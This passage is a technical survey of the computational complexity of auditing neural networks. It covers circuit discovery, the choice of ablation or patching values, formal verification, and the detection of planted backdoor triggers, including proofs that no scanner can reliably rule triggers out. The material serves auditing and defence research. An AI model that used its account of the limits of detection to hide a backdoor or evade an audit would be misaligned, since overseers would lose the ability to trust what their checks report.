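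The word "necessary" has other meanings in this literature. Adolfi and colleagues also describe necessary circuits informally as the neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits share. This requirement is stricter. The circuits {A} and {B} have no neuron in common, so neither A nor B is necessary in this sense. Li and Subramani measure necessity as the extra accuracy a model loses when they ablate a circuit instead of a random set of the same size and composition. A high score shows that the circuit matters, but the model may still be able to produce the behaviour without it.

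### The reduction from Hitting Set

Finding a necessary circuit is a case of the Hitting Set problem, because it means choosing at most $k$ neurons that include at least one from every sufficient circuit. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is hard by converting in the other direction, from any collection of sets to a network. All the connections below have weight 1, and the input is $x = 1$.

| Layer | Neurons | Bias | Receives signals from |
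|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One | 0 | The input $x$ |
| Element | One for each element | 0 | The input neuron |
| Set | One for each set | $-(m-1)$ for a set of $m$ elements | The neurons for its elements |
| Output | One | 0 | Every set neuron |

(The published proof gives the set neurons a bias of $-m$, which would keep them all at 0. The argument needs $-(m-1)$.)

A set neuron outputs 1 if the circuit contains the neurons for all of its elements, and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 if at least one set neuron is active. On the input 1, every set neuron in the full network is active, so a sufficient circuit must contain some set neuron and the neurons for all of its elements.

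Suppose the elements are p, q, r, s and t, and the sets are {p, q, r}, {r, s}, {p, t} and {s, t}. The neurons for r and t form a necessary circuit because every set contains r or t. If we delete both, all four set neurons and the output fall to 0. Deleting a single neuron is not enough, because no element belongs to all four sets and each set neuron corresponds to only one set.

Suppose the collection has a hitting set of size $k$. Every sufficient circuit contains all the elements of some set, and the hitting set includes at least one of them, so the hitting set's neurons form a necessary circuit of size $k$. Conversely, suppose the network has a necessary circuit of size $k$. For each set, the set neuron, its elements, and the input and output neurons form a sufficient circuit, so the necessary circuit contains either that set neuron or one of its elements. If we replace each set neuron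 in the necessary circuit with any element of its set, we get a hitting set of at most $k$ elements. A fast method for finding necessary circuits would therefore solve Hitting Set, which is NP-complete.

This network has no negative weights, so removing hidden neurons changes its output exactly when those neurons form a necessary circuit. The same construction therefore shows that the ablation and clamping problems are both NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove those two results separately, by reductions from Clique. In their ablation network, the neurons to remove suppress others, and removing them changes the output from 0 to 1, so an auditor's deletions can create a flaw as well as stop one.

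The example also shows how testing neurons one at a time can fail. Deleting any single hidden neuron leaves the output at 1, so each of the nine would score zero for importance, even though deleting r and t together stops the behaviour. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found a related problem in GPT-2, an early language model. Some components of a well-studied circuit matter only when other components are in particular states, and patching each component separately hides or inflates their importance. A ranking based on these effects can miss mechanisms that only a search over combinations of components would find.

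### Which questions remain open

The table gives the results of Adolfi and colleagues. The parameter in the fourth column is the number of neurons the auditor may choose. The class W[2] contains W[1], so a W[2]-hard problem is also W[1]-hard.

| Query | Local | Global | With the number of chosen neurons as parameter | Approximation within a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2; exact class open | W[1]-hard | Impossible if FPT ≠ W[1] |
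| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2; exact class open | W[1]-hard | Impossible if FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2; exact class open | W[2]-hard | Impossible if FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ2; exact class open | NP-hard, in Σ2; exact class open | W[1]-hard | Impossible if P ≠ NP |

The approximation results concern polynomial-time algorithms that look for the smallest set. They rule out the additive and multiplicative schemes described for sufficient circuits, and NP-hardness rules out the three probabilistic kinds under the same assumptions as before. Two entries could be stronger. Hitting Set is W[2]-hard when parameterized by $k$, and the reduction preserves $k$, so the necessary circuit query is W[2]-hard too. The hitting set network also rules out constant-factor approximation for ablation assuming only that P ≠ NP, a weaker assumption than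 FPT ≠ W[1], which implies it.

An auditor can use a SAT solver for local ablation, clamping and patching, since all three are in NP. Nobody has shown that the necessary circuit query is in NP, even for one input, but an auditor could still answer it by alternating between two solvers. The first finds a smallest set of neurons that includes at least one from every sufficient circuit found so far. The second searches for a sufficient circuit that contains none of those neurons. If it finds one, the first solver runs again with that circuit added. If no such circuit exists, the set is a smallest necessary circuit. Reaching this point may take exponentially many rounds.

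Adolfi and colleagues conjecture that the gap they proved between local and global sufficient circuits extends to their other queries. If so, the global entries would be harder than NP. The Σ2 entry for global necessary circuits applies when the chosen neurons must include at least one neuron from every circuit that is sufficient on at least one input. In another version of the query, they need only include a neuron from every circuit that is sufficient on all inputs. The task is then to decide whether some set of neurons exists such that every circuit containing none of them fails on some input. This has one more alternation between "some" and "every" than Σ2 allows, so the Σ2 entry may not cover this version.

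### The choice of replacement value

Ablation sets a neuron's output to zero, and critics object that zero is arbitrary. A neuron may never output zero in ordinary use, and the layers after it have adapted to the values it does output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates a component's output into its average over a reference set of inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zeroing the output removes both parts, while replacing the output with its average removes only the deviation.

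Removing a component can affect a model very differently from replacing it. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studies registers, extra slots that some image models use for information about the whole picture. Setting DINOv3's registers to zero cut its classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with average values, matched random noise or registers from other images changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy depended on the registers holding plausible values, but those values did not have to come from the image being classified.

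Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same pattern in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values barely changed from question to question. Zeroing had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, and Yavuz saw no sign that it carried information about any particular capital.

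Zeroing neurons is the right test for an auditor who intends to delete them, because it reproduces the planned intervention, but it is poor evidence about what the neurons compute.

The choice of value also affects which circuits count as sufficient. In the network that computes $A + B - C$, B suffices alone only because running it alone sets C to zero. Suppose the excluded neurons instead take their values from another request, on which A and B output 0 and C outputs 1. Then B alone gives a sum of 0, the only sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, B, C}, and A by itself is a necessary circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports this effect in transformers. Keeping only the components that its method had linked to a prediction preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when all other components were set to zero, but in 3% when they were given values from other inputs. Zeroing had also deleted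 the components that opposed the prediction. When the linked components were removed instead, the choice of value changed the result by at most seven points.

### Why realistic values do not make the search easy

The patching query is NP-hard even though it uses values that the network produces on a real input. Adolfi and colleagues prove this by reduction from Dominating Set, the special case of Hitting Set where the task is to choose $k$ vertices of a graph so that every other vertex has a chosen neighbour. Their network has one input for each vertex and a hidden neuron that copies it. For each vertex, another neuron checks whether the copies for that vertex and all its neighbours are 1, and the network outputs 1 only if every check fails. The output is therefore 0 on the all-ones input $x$, where every check passes, and 1 on the all-zeros input $y$.

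Patching a vertex's copy with its value from $y$ makes the checks fail for that vertex and its neighbours. The output on $x$ therefore switches to $M(y)$ exactly when the patched vertices form a dominating set. Patching a check directly is no better, since patching the same vertex's copy also makes that check fail. The difficulty lies in choosing which neurons to patch and doesn't depend on the patched values being 0. If the hidden neurons instead output 1 for an input of 0 and 0 for an input of 1, the same argument works with patched values of 1.

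Results from realistic replacement values can also be hard to interpret. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work in which patching changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, not the one that normally carries the information. A circuit that holds up under one set of replacement values may also fail under another. Hadad and colleagues tested circuits from four small vision networks while varying the values of the excluded components over a continuous range. Only 38% to 58% of the circuits found by replacing components with zeros stayed faithful throughout the range, and those found using averages did no better overall, at 33% to 63%. A verification program could guarantee faithfulness over the whole range, but it took between about three minutes and an hour and a half to find one circuit, while the ordinary methods took well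 under a second.

In large models, researchers narrow the search first. Yavuz gave three language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Copying in the values that 12 neurons had on the simpler question about the hero made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", and the same method worked in 28 of 32 cases across the three models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

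Those are exact minimum sizes, but only within 12 neurons that Yavuz had chosen by their individual effects, so a smaller set could exist elsewhere in the model. Checking every group of 12 neurons is infeasible, because the language models that Li and Subramani studied have at least 229,376 MLP neurons each, which gives at least $4\times 10^{55}$ such groups.

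## Questions about every possible input: global circuits, hidden triggers and faulty weights

An auditor who has disabled the security flaw on one request does not yet know whether another request can still activate it. Finding out requires reasoning about every input the model could receive, and the difficulty depends on what else is unknown. Checking a given network against a given safety property is coNP-complete. Looking for a circuit or trigger that works for every input is Σ2-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. If the weights can also vary continuously, it becomes a problem about polynomial equations.

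### Verifying that no input is unsafe

In the standard form of verification, the auditor has a network, a set of admitted inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and must decide whether any admitted input gives an unsafe output. Both sets are described by linear inequalities, such as "every feature lies between 0 and 1". A complete verifier is a program that always answers this question correctly, given enough time. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that the question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The opposite question, whether every admitted input gives a safe output, is therefore coNP-complete.

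The proof that the reachability question is in NP relies on activation patterns. On any input, each ReLU neuron is either active and passes on its weighted sum, or inactive and outputs 0. Fixing which neurons are active makes the whole network a linear function. Linear programming, a fast method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can then determine whether some admitted input produces both that pattern and an unsafe output. If so, the pattern is a short proof that the network is unsafe. Katz and colleagues had used the unsafe input itself as the proof in 2017, but they did not show that such an input needs only a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange showed this, so an unsafe input also works as a proof.

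To prove hardness, they convert logical formulas into networks. Take a formula with two clauses, "not $u$ or $v$" and "not $u$ or not $v$", which must both be true. With $u$ and $v$ as inputs between 0 and 1, the network computes

$$y = \left|u-\tfrac12\right| + \left|v-\tfrac12\right| - \mathrm{relu}(u-v) - \mathrm{relu}(u+v-1),$$

and an output of 1 or more is unsafe. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so the network has six hidden neurons in a single layer.

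The two absolute values add up to 1 if $u$ and $v$ are each 0 or 1, and to less than 1 otherwise. When both inputs are 0 or 1, the third term subtracts 1 if the first clause is false, and the fourth does the same for the second clause. The output therefore reaches 1 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula, which here means $u = 0$ with $v$ equal to 0 or 1. If we add the clauses "$u$ or $v$" and "$u$ or not $v$", no assignment satisfies all four, and the output of the enlarged network never rises above 0. A fast complete verifier would therefore give a fast test for whether a given formula is satisfiable.

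The absolute values are essential because the network accepts fractions as well as 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues had tried to exclude fractions with a different set of neurons, but Sälzer and Lange showed that those neurons let through every value between 0 and 1. Their corrected proof establishes hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A separate construction needs only three values for the weights and biases: one negative, one positive and zero. Both constructions add inputs as the formula grows, so they don't show whether the problem is also hard for networks with few inputs.

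Computers round their numbers, so a guarantee that holds in exact arithmetic can fail on real hardware. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that rounding does not make verification easier. If the network's weights already use a fixed number format, deciding whether an unsafe output is reachable remains NP-complete. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard if the number format is part of the question and the safety property can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including everything in Σ2. A question needs only seven digits to specify that numbers are a million bits long, so an unsafe input may be far longer than the question.

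Confirming that a proposed circuit matches the whole network is also a verification problem. Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the network at a shared input layer and use a verifier to check whether their outputs ever differ by more than a set tolerance. In general this is as hard as any other verification. In some networks, one neuron carries the signal for an unsafe output, as the hidden neuron does in the toy network with 40 inputs. Without that neuron the output is always 0, so the remaining circuit matches the network on every input if and only if no input is unsafe. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows how to build such a network from any formula, so that the signal is zero on every input if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable.

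Wurm places several other security properties in the same class. A lender might need to show that a credit score never falls when an applicant's income rises, or that the score does not depend on a part of the application that should stay secret. Both properties concern pairs of inputs, so the auditor runs two copies of the network and uses a verifier to check whether any permitted pair breaks the rule.

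### What an added quantifier does

Logicians call "some" and "every" quantifiers. Verification involves one ("every input"), and the search for a global circuit involves two ("some circuit, every input").

The order of the quantifiers "some" and "every" affects a question's difficulty more than their number. Asking whether some trigger works on some input takes a single search, because one guess can include both. Asking whether some trigger works on every input is harder, because each candidate trigger must be checked against all inputs. The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how often the quantifiers alternate. NP and coNP form the first level. The second level consists of Σ2, for questions that start with "some", and Π2, for questions that start with "every".

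Wurm uses this ordering to classify questions about ReLU networks. If the weights are fixed, a formula about as long as the network can describe everything it does using only linear equations and inequalities. For example, $y = \mathrm{relu}(z)$ means that either $z \ge 0$ and $y = z$, or $z \le 0$ and $y = 0$. A theorem Sontag proved in 1985 shows that any question about the network is no higher than the level its quantifiers indicate. This is only an upper limit, so each question needs its own reduction to show that it is that hard. The table combines Wurm's classification with the result of Adolfi and colleagues on global circuits.

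| Question about a ReLU network with fixed weights | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does an admitted input give an unsafe output? | Some input | NP-complete |
| Is the output safe on every admitted input? | Every input | coNP-complete |
| Is the output independent of a secret part of the input? | Every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Do all inputs that give outputs in a certain range lie close together? | Every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
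| Does a circuit of at most $u$ neurons match the network everywhere? | Some circuit, every input | Σ2-complete |
| Does a trigger force a chosen class? | Some trigger, every input | Σ2-complete |
| Can a small change to any admitted input alter its class? | Every input, some change | In Π2; hardness open |
| Can a thief remove a watermark and keep the behaviour on admitted inputs? | Some new network, every input | In Σ2 if the new weights have few digits; hardness open |

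### Circuits that match the network everywhere

The clique network was enough to prove that finding a small global circuit is NP-hard, but it had only two possible inputs, so checking a circuit on all of them was easy. To show that the problem is Σ2-complete, Adolfi and colleagues needed a network in which this check is also hard. They started from a problem about tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment.

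The formula is a list of terms joined by "or", and each term is a list of conditions joined by "and". Minimum DNF tautology is the problem of deciding whether some selection of at most $k$ terms is still a tautology. Suppose the terms are "$p$", "not $p$", "not $p$ and $q$" and "not $q$". The first two are enough, because $p$ is either true or false. The terms "$p$", "not $p$ and $q$" and "not $q$" also form a tautology, and none of them can be removed, even though this selection is larger than the first. In general, checking whether even one selection is a tautology is coNP-complete, and the number of selections can grow exponentially with the number of terms.

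The conversion produces a network with five layers. Here $n$ is the number of variables. Every connection has weight 1 except those into the neurons for negated variables, which have weight −1.

| Layer | Neurons | Bias | Output is 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One for each variable | 0 | The variable is true |
| Literal | Two for each variable, one plain and one negated | 0 (plain), 1 (negated) | The variable is true (plain) or false (negated) |
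| Term | One for each term of $m$ conditions | $-(m-1)$ | All the term's conditions hold |
| Term (same layer) | One check neuron | $-(n-1)$ | $n$ literal neurons are active |
| Gate | One for each term | −1 | The term neuron and the check neuron are both active |
| Output | One | 0 | At least one gate is active |

(The published proof omits the minus sign in the check neuron's bias. The argument needs it.)

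Because the formula is a tautology, the full network outputs 1 on every input, and a global circuit must do the same. On any input, exactly $n$ of the $2n$ literal neurons are active. If a circuit lacks a literal neuron, some input leaves only $n-1$ active, the check neuron falls to 0 and all the gates close. Every global circuit therefore contains all the input and literal neurons, the check neuron and the output neuron. Global circuits can differ only in which terms they keep, and each kept term adds two neurons. The output is 1 on every input exactly when the kept terms form a tautology, so the network has a global circuit of $3n + 2k + 2$ neurons exactly when some $k$ of the terms form a tautology.

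The network in the example has 16 neurons, and its smallest global circuit has 12. A circuit with only the term "$p$" has 10 neurons. It gives the right output when $p$ is true and the wrong output otherwise. An auditor whose test requests all happened to make $p$ true would accept this circuit, although it fails on half of all possible inputs.

Researchers see failures of this kind in language models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task, in three models. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did. One task lists objects in boxes and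 asks what a particular box contains. Circuits were scored for faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than a model with the whole circuit disabled. A circuit found from questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Adolfi and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the gap between local and global complexity. The theorem explains why no fast method can guarantee finding a small circuit that works everywhere, but the box circuit failed for a simpler reason. The data contained no questions about the eighth object, so even a search with unlimited computing power could not have identified the components needed only for those questions. Better data can fix this. A circuit that Rai and colleagues found from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box task, while one found from an equal mixture of the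 two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The complexity result matters most for inputs that nobody thought to include, because the auditor cannot sample those and must instead prove something about them.

### Hidden triggers

An attacker could have planted the security flaw in the code-writing model by tampering with its training data. In the classic attack on image classifiers, a small patch of fixed pixels makes the model report the attacker's chosen class, whatever else is in the picture.

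In Wurm's definition, the auditor has a network $N$, a set $I$ of input positions that the patch covers, a finite list $G$ of values that each position can take, a set $A$ of admitted inputs and a target class $j$. The question is whether

$$\exists\,\tau \in G^I \;\; \forall x \in A:\quad \text{the class of } N(x \text{ with } \tau \text{ written over } I) \text{ is } j.$$

The pattern $\tau$ is the trigger. In the 40-input toy network, the flaw has a trigger only if the patch covers all 40 positions, because one absent detail outside the patch would prevent the flaw.

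The definition is stricter than the ordinary idea of a backdoor because the trigger must work on every admitted input, so a trigger that fails on one picture in a thousand does not count. It is also looser because the network need not behave normally without the trigger, so a network that always outputs class $j$ counts as having a trigger. The auditor can rule out that case by finding one ordinary input that the network assigns to a different class.

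Trigger detection is in Σ2 because, once a trigger is guessed, checking it is an ordinary verification problem. Wurm proves that trigger detection is also Σ2-hard by reducing from a Σ2-complete problem. Given a formula whose variables are split into two groups, the problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula false for every setting of the second. In the reduction, the patch covers the inputs that represent the first group, and the remaining inputs represent the second.

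The network counts satisfied clauses. For each variable with input value $z$, it computes two signals,

$$z^+ = \min(1, \max(0, 2z-1)), \qquad z^- = \min(1, \max(0, 1-2z)),$$

which represent "true" and "false". An input of 1 gives $z^+ = 1$ and $z^- = 0$, and an input of 0 gives the reverse. The network adds up the signals for the conditions in each clause and caps the sum at 1. The total over all $m$ clauses is $M$. A second output has the constant value $m - \tfrac12$ and stands for the target class, so the network reports the target exactly when $M$ is below $m - \tfrac12$.

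The earlier example has two clauses, "not $u$ or $v$" and "not $u$ or not $v$", so the threshold is 1.5. Here the patch covers $u$.

| $u$ (patch) | $v$ (rest of input) | First clause | Second clause | $M$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Target |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Target |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Other |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Other |

Setting $u = 1$ forces the target class, and setting $u = 0$ does not. The trigger works even when the rest of the input takes fractional values. With $u = 1$, the count is $v^+ + v^-$, and at most one of those signals is above zero, so $M$ never exceeds 1. If $v$ is 0.8, for example, $M$ is 0.6.

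The general argument works the same way. If a setting of the patch makes the formula unsatisfiable, every input fails at least one clause, so $M$ is at most $m - 1$ and the network always outputs the target class. Otherwise, some input satisfies all $m$ clauses, and the network outputs the other class on that input. A trigger therefore exists exactly when the answer to the original Σ2 question is yes.

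### Why a fast verifier would not make a fast scanner

An auditor can confirm that an input is unsafe by running the model on it once. Confirming a trigger is coNP-complete, because the trigger must work on every input. Showing that no trigger exists is even harder, because it requires, for every possible trigger, an input on which that trigger fails.

Suppose an auditor had a complete verifier that returned every result instantly. The obvious scanner would run it once for each possible trigger. This is manageable for a patch of ten yes-or-no details, which has 1,024 settings, but a patch of three by three pixels with 256 brightness levels per pixel has about $4.7\times 10^{21}$.

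Wurm shows that no complete method for detecting triggers can manage with polynomially many calls unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. If such a method existed, trigger detection would belong to the class P<sup>NP</sup>, which contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with instant answers to NP questions. (The algorithm can also get answers to coNP questions by swapping yes and no.) Trigger detection is Σ2-complete, so every other problem in Σ2 would belong to P<sup>NP</sup> too, and all the higher levels of the hierarchy would then reduce to P<sup>NP</sup>. Theorists doubt this for much the same reason that they doubt NP = coNP, since either would mean that adding alternations eventually stops making problems harder.

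The result covers scanners that choose each verifier call based on earlier answers. One such scanner could alternate between two solvers, as in the search for necessary circuits, with one proposing triggers and the other looking for inputs on which the triggers fail. On some networks, this scanner needs more than polynomially many rounds unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

Practical scanners such as Neural Cleanse search for promising triggers and test each one. Wurm points out that they use heuristics to choose which triggers to test. A heuristic can still find many real backdoors, but the theorem rules out a quick scan whose negative result is reliable for every network.

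### Triggers between the permitted values

Many scanners use gradients, which measure how a small change to the patch would affect the output. To compute them, scanners let the patch vary continuously, even if real inputs can take only certain values. Wurm shows that this can make a clean network look as if it has a hidden trigger.

Changing the first clause of the worked case to "$u$ or $v$", while keeping the second as "not $u$ or not $v$", illustrates the problem. If $u = 1$, setting $v = 0$ satisfies both clauses, and if $u = 0$, setting $v = 1$ does. Neither value of $u$ forces the target class, so the network has no trigger. But if the scanner tries $u = \tfrac12$, both signals for $u$ are 0, so "$u$" and "not $u$" are both false. The clauses reduce to "$v$" and "not $v$", the count never exceeds 1, and the network outputs the target class for every $v$. The scanner therefore finds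 that $u = \tfrac12$ works perfectly as a trigger, although no real input can contain that value.

Wurm offers this as a possible explanation for the "triggers" that scanners reconstruct in models where nobody planted one. The explanation is untested, since the paper contains no experiments on real scanners, and how well it applies depends on the kind of input. A detail in a request is either present or absent, and no word lies halfway between two others, but a pixel can be mid-grey. If $u$ were the brightness of a pixel with 256 levels, the value 127/255 would be permitted and would keep the count below 1.01, so the network really would have a trigger.

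For discrete inputs, an auditor can expose this kind of false alarm by rounding the reconstructed trigger to permitted values and checking the result. In the example, both 0 and 1 fail the check. Detecting continuous triggers is in Σ2, but whether it is Σ2-hard remains open. Wurm's reduction does not prove hardness, because the value $\tfrac12$ has no counterpart in the original formula.

### When the weights are uncertain

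All the results so far treat the weights as known constants. But memory errors and attacks can change stored weights, and analog chips represent weights as physical quantities, so each weight is slightly uncertain. Wurm therefore asks whether some combination of weights within given tolerances and some allowed input can produce an unsafe output. Both quantifiers are existential, so the problem might seem to belong in NP, like ordinary reachability.

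The problem is probably harder when the weights are also unknown, because the unknowns then multiply one another. Consider a chain of two connections with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and no ReLU. Its output, $w_2 w_1 x$, is linear in $x$ if the weights are known but a product of three unknowns if they are not, and longer chains give longer products. The auditor has to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This problem is called the existential theory of the reals, and the problems that reduce to it form the class ∃ℝ. The class contains NP and lies within PSPACE, but no one has shown that it lies within the polynomial hierarchy.

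Wurm proves that the question about faulty weights is ∃ℝ-complete. The reduction starts from systems with two kinds of equation, $a + b = c$ and $ab = 1$, in which each unknown lies in a given interval between ½ and 2. A small system of this kind is

$$b + b = a, \qquad ab = 1.$$

Its only solution in that range is $a = \sqrt2$ and $b = 1/\sqrt2$.

This system can be turned into a network whose input is fixed at 1. The input connects to two neurons through uncertain weights $a$ and $b$, so the neurons have the values $a$ and $b$. A third uncertain weight, $q$, is shared by two connections. The one from the input gives a neuron the value $q$, and the one from the neuron with value $a$ gives another neuron the value $qa$. The output counts as unsafe if $b + b = a$, $q = b$ and $qa = 1$. Each condition is linear in the neurons' values, but the last two together require $ab = 1$.

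This network can reach an unsafe output, but only with irrational weights. These weights cannot be written exactly as a list of fractions, so they cannot serve as the usual certificate for an NP problem, which is a solution written in a reasonable number of digits. Because the network has no ReLU neurons, linear programming could verify it in polynomial time if the weights were fixed, so the added difficulty comes entirely from the uncertain weights.

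The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even on more precise hardware, with tolerances that shrink in inverse proportion to any chosen power of the number of weights. For ReLU networks, the opposite question of whether every combination of weights and inputs is safe is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ. Many complete verifiers translate a network into a mixed-integer linear program, which combines linear inequalities with yes-or-no variables for the ReLU neurons. Wurm notes that no such program of polynomial size can handle uncertain weights in general unless ∃ℝ = NP.

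Some realistic faults fall outside the theorem. The proof requires a weight that the network uses on two connections. This is normal in convolutional networks for images, where one stored weight is used at many positions, but the complexity is open if every weight belongs to a single connection or if only one weight is faulty. The proof also defines unsafe outputs by exact equations, whereas engineers usually care about a range of bad outputs. The theorem is most relevant to analog hardware, because in digital memory each weight has only finitely many possible values. In the digital case, a nondeterministic algorithm can guess the faulty weights and their values, which leaves an ordinary reachability problem and puts the question back in NP.

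The same distinction affects repair, in which a developer looks for a change to at most $k$ weights that makes the network safe on every admitted input. Whether such a change exists is a question of the form "some weights, every input". If the new weights can vary continuously, Wurm places the problem in a class one level above ∃ℝ. If they come from a finite list, the problem is in Σ2, and Wurm conjectures that it is Σ2-complete. Finding a few neurons to ablate so that the security flaw appears on no request belongs to the finite case, because each neuron is either kept or removed, and each choice of neurons must be verified separately.

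## Which parameters make an audit feasible

The hardness results so far relate an audit's difficulty to the size of the whole network. A hard query could still be manageable if its difficulty grew explosively only with a quantity that stays small in practice, such as the network's depth or the number of suspect neurons. Researchers have studied most of the obvious candidates and found that few help. The most useful is one the auditor chooses.

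### Three rates of growth

Let $n$ be the number of neurons and $k$ the parameter that might stay small. The table compares three running times, counted in steps.

| Running time | $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 5$ | $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 20$ | $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, $k = 5$ | Effect of doubling $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^k\cdot n$ | 32,000 | About $10^9$ | 32 million | Twice as long |
| $n^k$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{60}$ | $10^{30}$ | $2^k$ times as long |
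| $2^n$ | About $10^{301}$ | About $10^{301}$ | About $10^{301{,}030}$ | The number of steps is squared |

A computer that performs a billion steps a second needs about 12 days for $10^{15}$ steps and 30 trillion years for $10^{30}$.

For any fixed $k$, both $2^k\cdot n$ and $n^k$ are polynomial in $n$. With a running time of $2^k\cdot n$, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network, because $k$ affects just the constant factor. With $n^k$, each increase of one in $k$ multiplies the work by the size of the network. Complexity theorists call problems of this second kind XP. "Polynomial for each fixed $k$" is therefore a much weaker guarantee than fixed-parameter tractability, and for a network with a million neurons it is of little use beyond $k = 2$ or 3.

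### Depth, weights and circuit size

The network that encodes Clique shows why most properties of a model do not make circuit discovery easier. Almost every property of this network is constant or depends only on the clique size $k$.

| Quantity | Value in the clique network | Value for $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4 | 4 |
| Input neurons, output neurons | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 |
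| Largest bias, ignoring its sign | $k(k-1)/2 - 1$ | 44 |
| Neurons in the requested circuit | $k(k-1)/2 + k + 2$ | 57 |
| Widest layer of the requested circuit | $k(k-1)/2$ | 45 |
| Neurons in the whole network | Vertices + edges + 2 | No limit |

Suppose a tool found small sufficient circuits in time $f\cdot n^c$, where $f$ could be any function of all the quantities in the table except the last. On the clique network those quantities depend only on $k$, so the tool would find cliques in time $f(k)\cdot n^c$. Clique is W[1]-hard, so no such tool exists unless FPT = W[1]. Adolfi and colleagues list twelve parameters of the model and the requested circuit for which this argument works, both individually and in combination.

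Several natural ways to simplify an audit therefore come with no general guarantee of making it feasible. The search would remain W[1]-hard even if the developer built a shallower model, gave it a single yes-or-no output and rounded its weights to a few bits, and the auditor accepted only circuits of at most 57 neurons.

Slightly fewer parameters have been shown not to help with the other circuit queries. The proof for patching uses a network with one input for every vertex of a graph, so it does not cover models with few inputs. The proof for necessary circuits uses biases that grow with the sizes of the sets, so it does not cover models with small biases. Keeping the depth, weight size and number of chosen neurons small does not help with any of the circuit queries.

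The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of neurons, $n$, but only trivially, because an auditor can try every subset of the neurons. This takes at most $2^n$ runs for a local query. For a global query, the auditor must also try each circuit on every yes-or-no input. The exponential growth depends only on $n$, but $n$ is large. Exhaustive search would solve the 13-neuron clique network in 2,048 runs, one for each subset of its eleven hidden neurons, but would be infeasible for a network with 100 neurons. Depth and maximum width together also work as parameters, since their product bounds the number of neurons. The results for sufficient circuits do not settle whether a small width helps on its own.

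### The number of inputs

Verification only checks whether any input gives an unsafe output, without searching over circuits. The input dimension, or number of input variables, matters more here. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) shows that shallow ReLU networks, which have one hidden layer, can be verified in time polynomial in the number of neurons if the input dimension is fixed.

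Their method is geometric. Each hidden neuron switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary in the space of inputs, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. The boundaries cut the space into regions, and inside each region the network is a linear function, so linear programming can check the region for unsafe outputs. With $h$ hidden neurons and $d$ inputs, the number of regions is at most

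$$\binom{h}{0}+\binom{h}{1}+\dots+\binom{h}{d}.$$

A hundred neurons have about $10^{30}$ combinations of active and inactive, but with two inputs no more than 5,051 of them can occur. With ten inputs the limit rises to about $1.9\times 10^{13}$. The full running time that Ferlez and Shoukry prove is

$$q\cdot O\!\left(\frac{m\,d^2\,h^{d+2}}{d!}\right)\cdot L,$$

where $m$ is the number of outputs, $q$ is the number of inequalities that define a safe output, and $L$ is the time for one linear program. The dimension $d$ is in the exponent of $h$, so this is an XP algorithm.

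A similar bound holds for two-level lattice networks, which take the minimum of each of several groups of linear functions and then the maximum of those minimums. These networks can represent any function a ReLU network can. But converting a deep network into this form can require exponentially many neurons, so the bound does not make deep networks easy to verify.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, even for shallow networks, no method can move $d$ out of the exponent of the running time unless FPT = W[1]. Unlike the earlier reductions from logical formulas, their proof keeps the number of inputs small. It encodes the search for a clique of size $k$ in a network with only $k$ inputs, however large the graph is.

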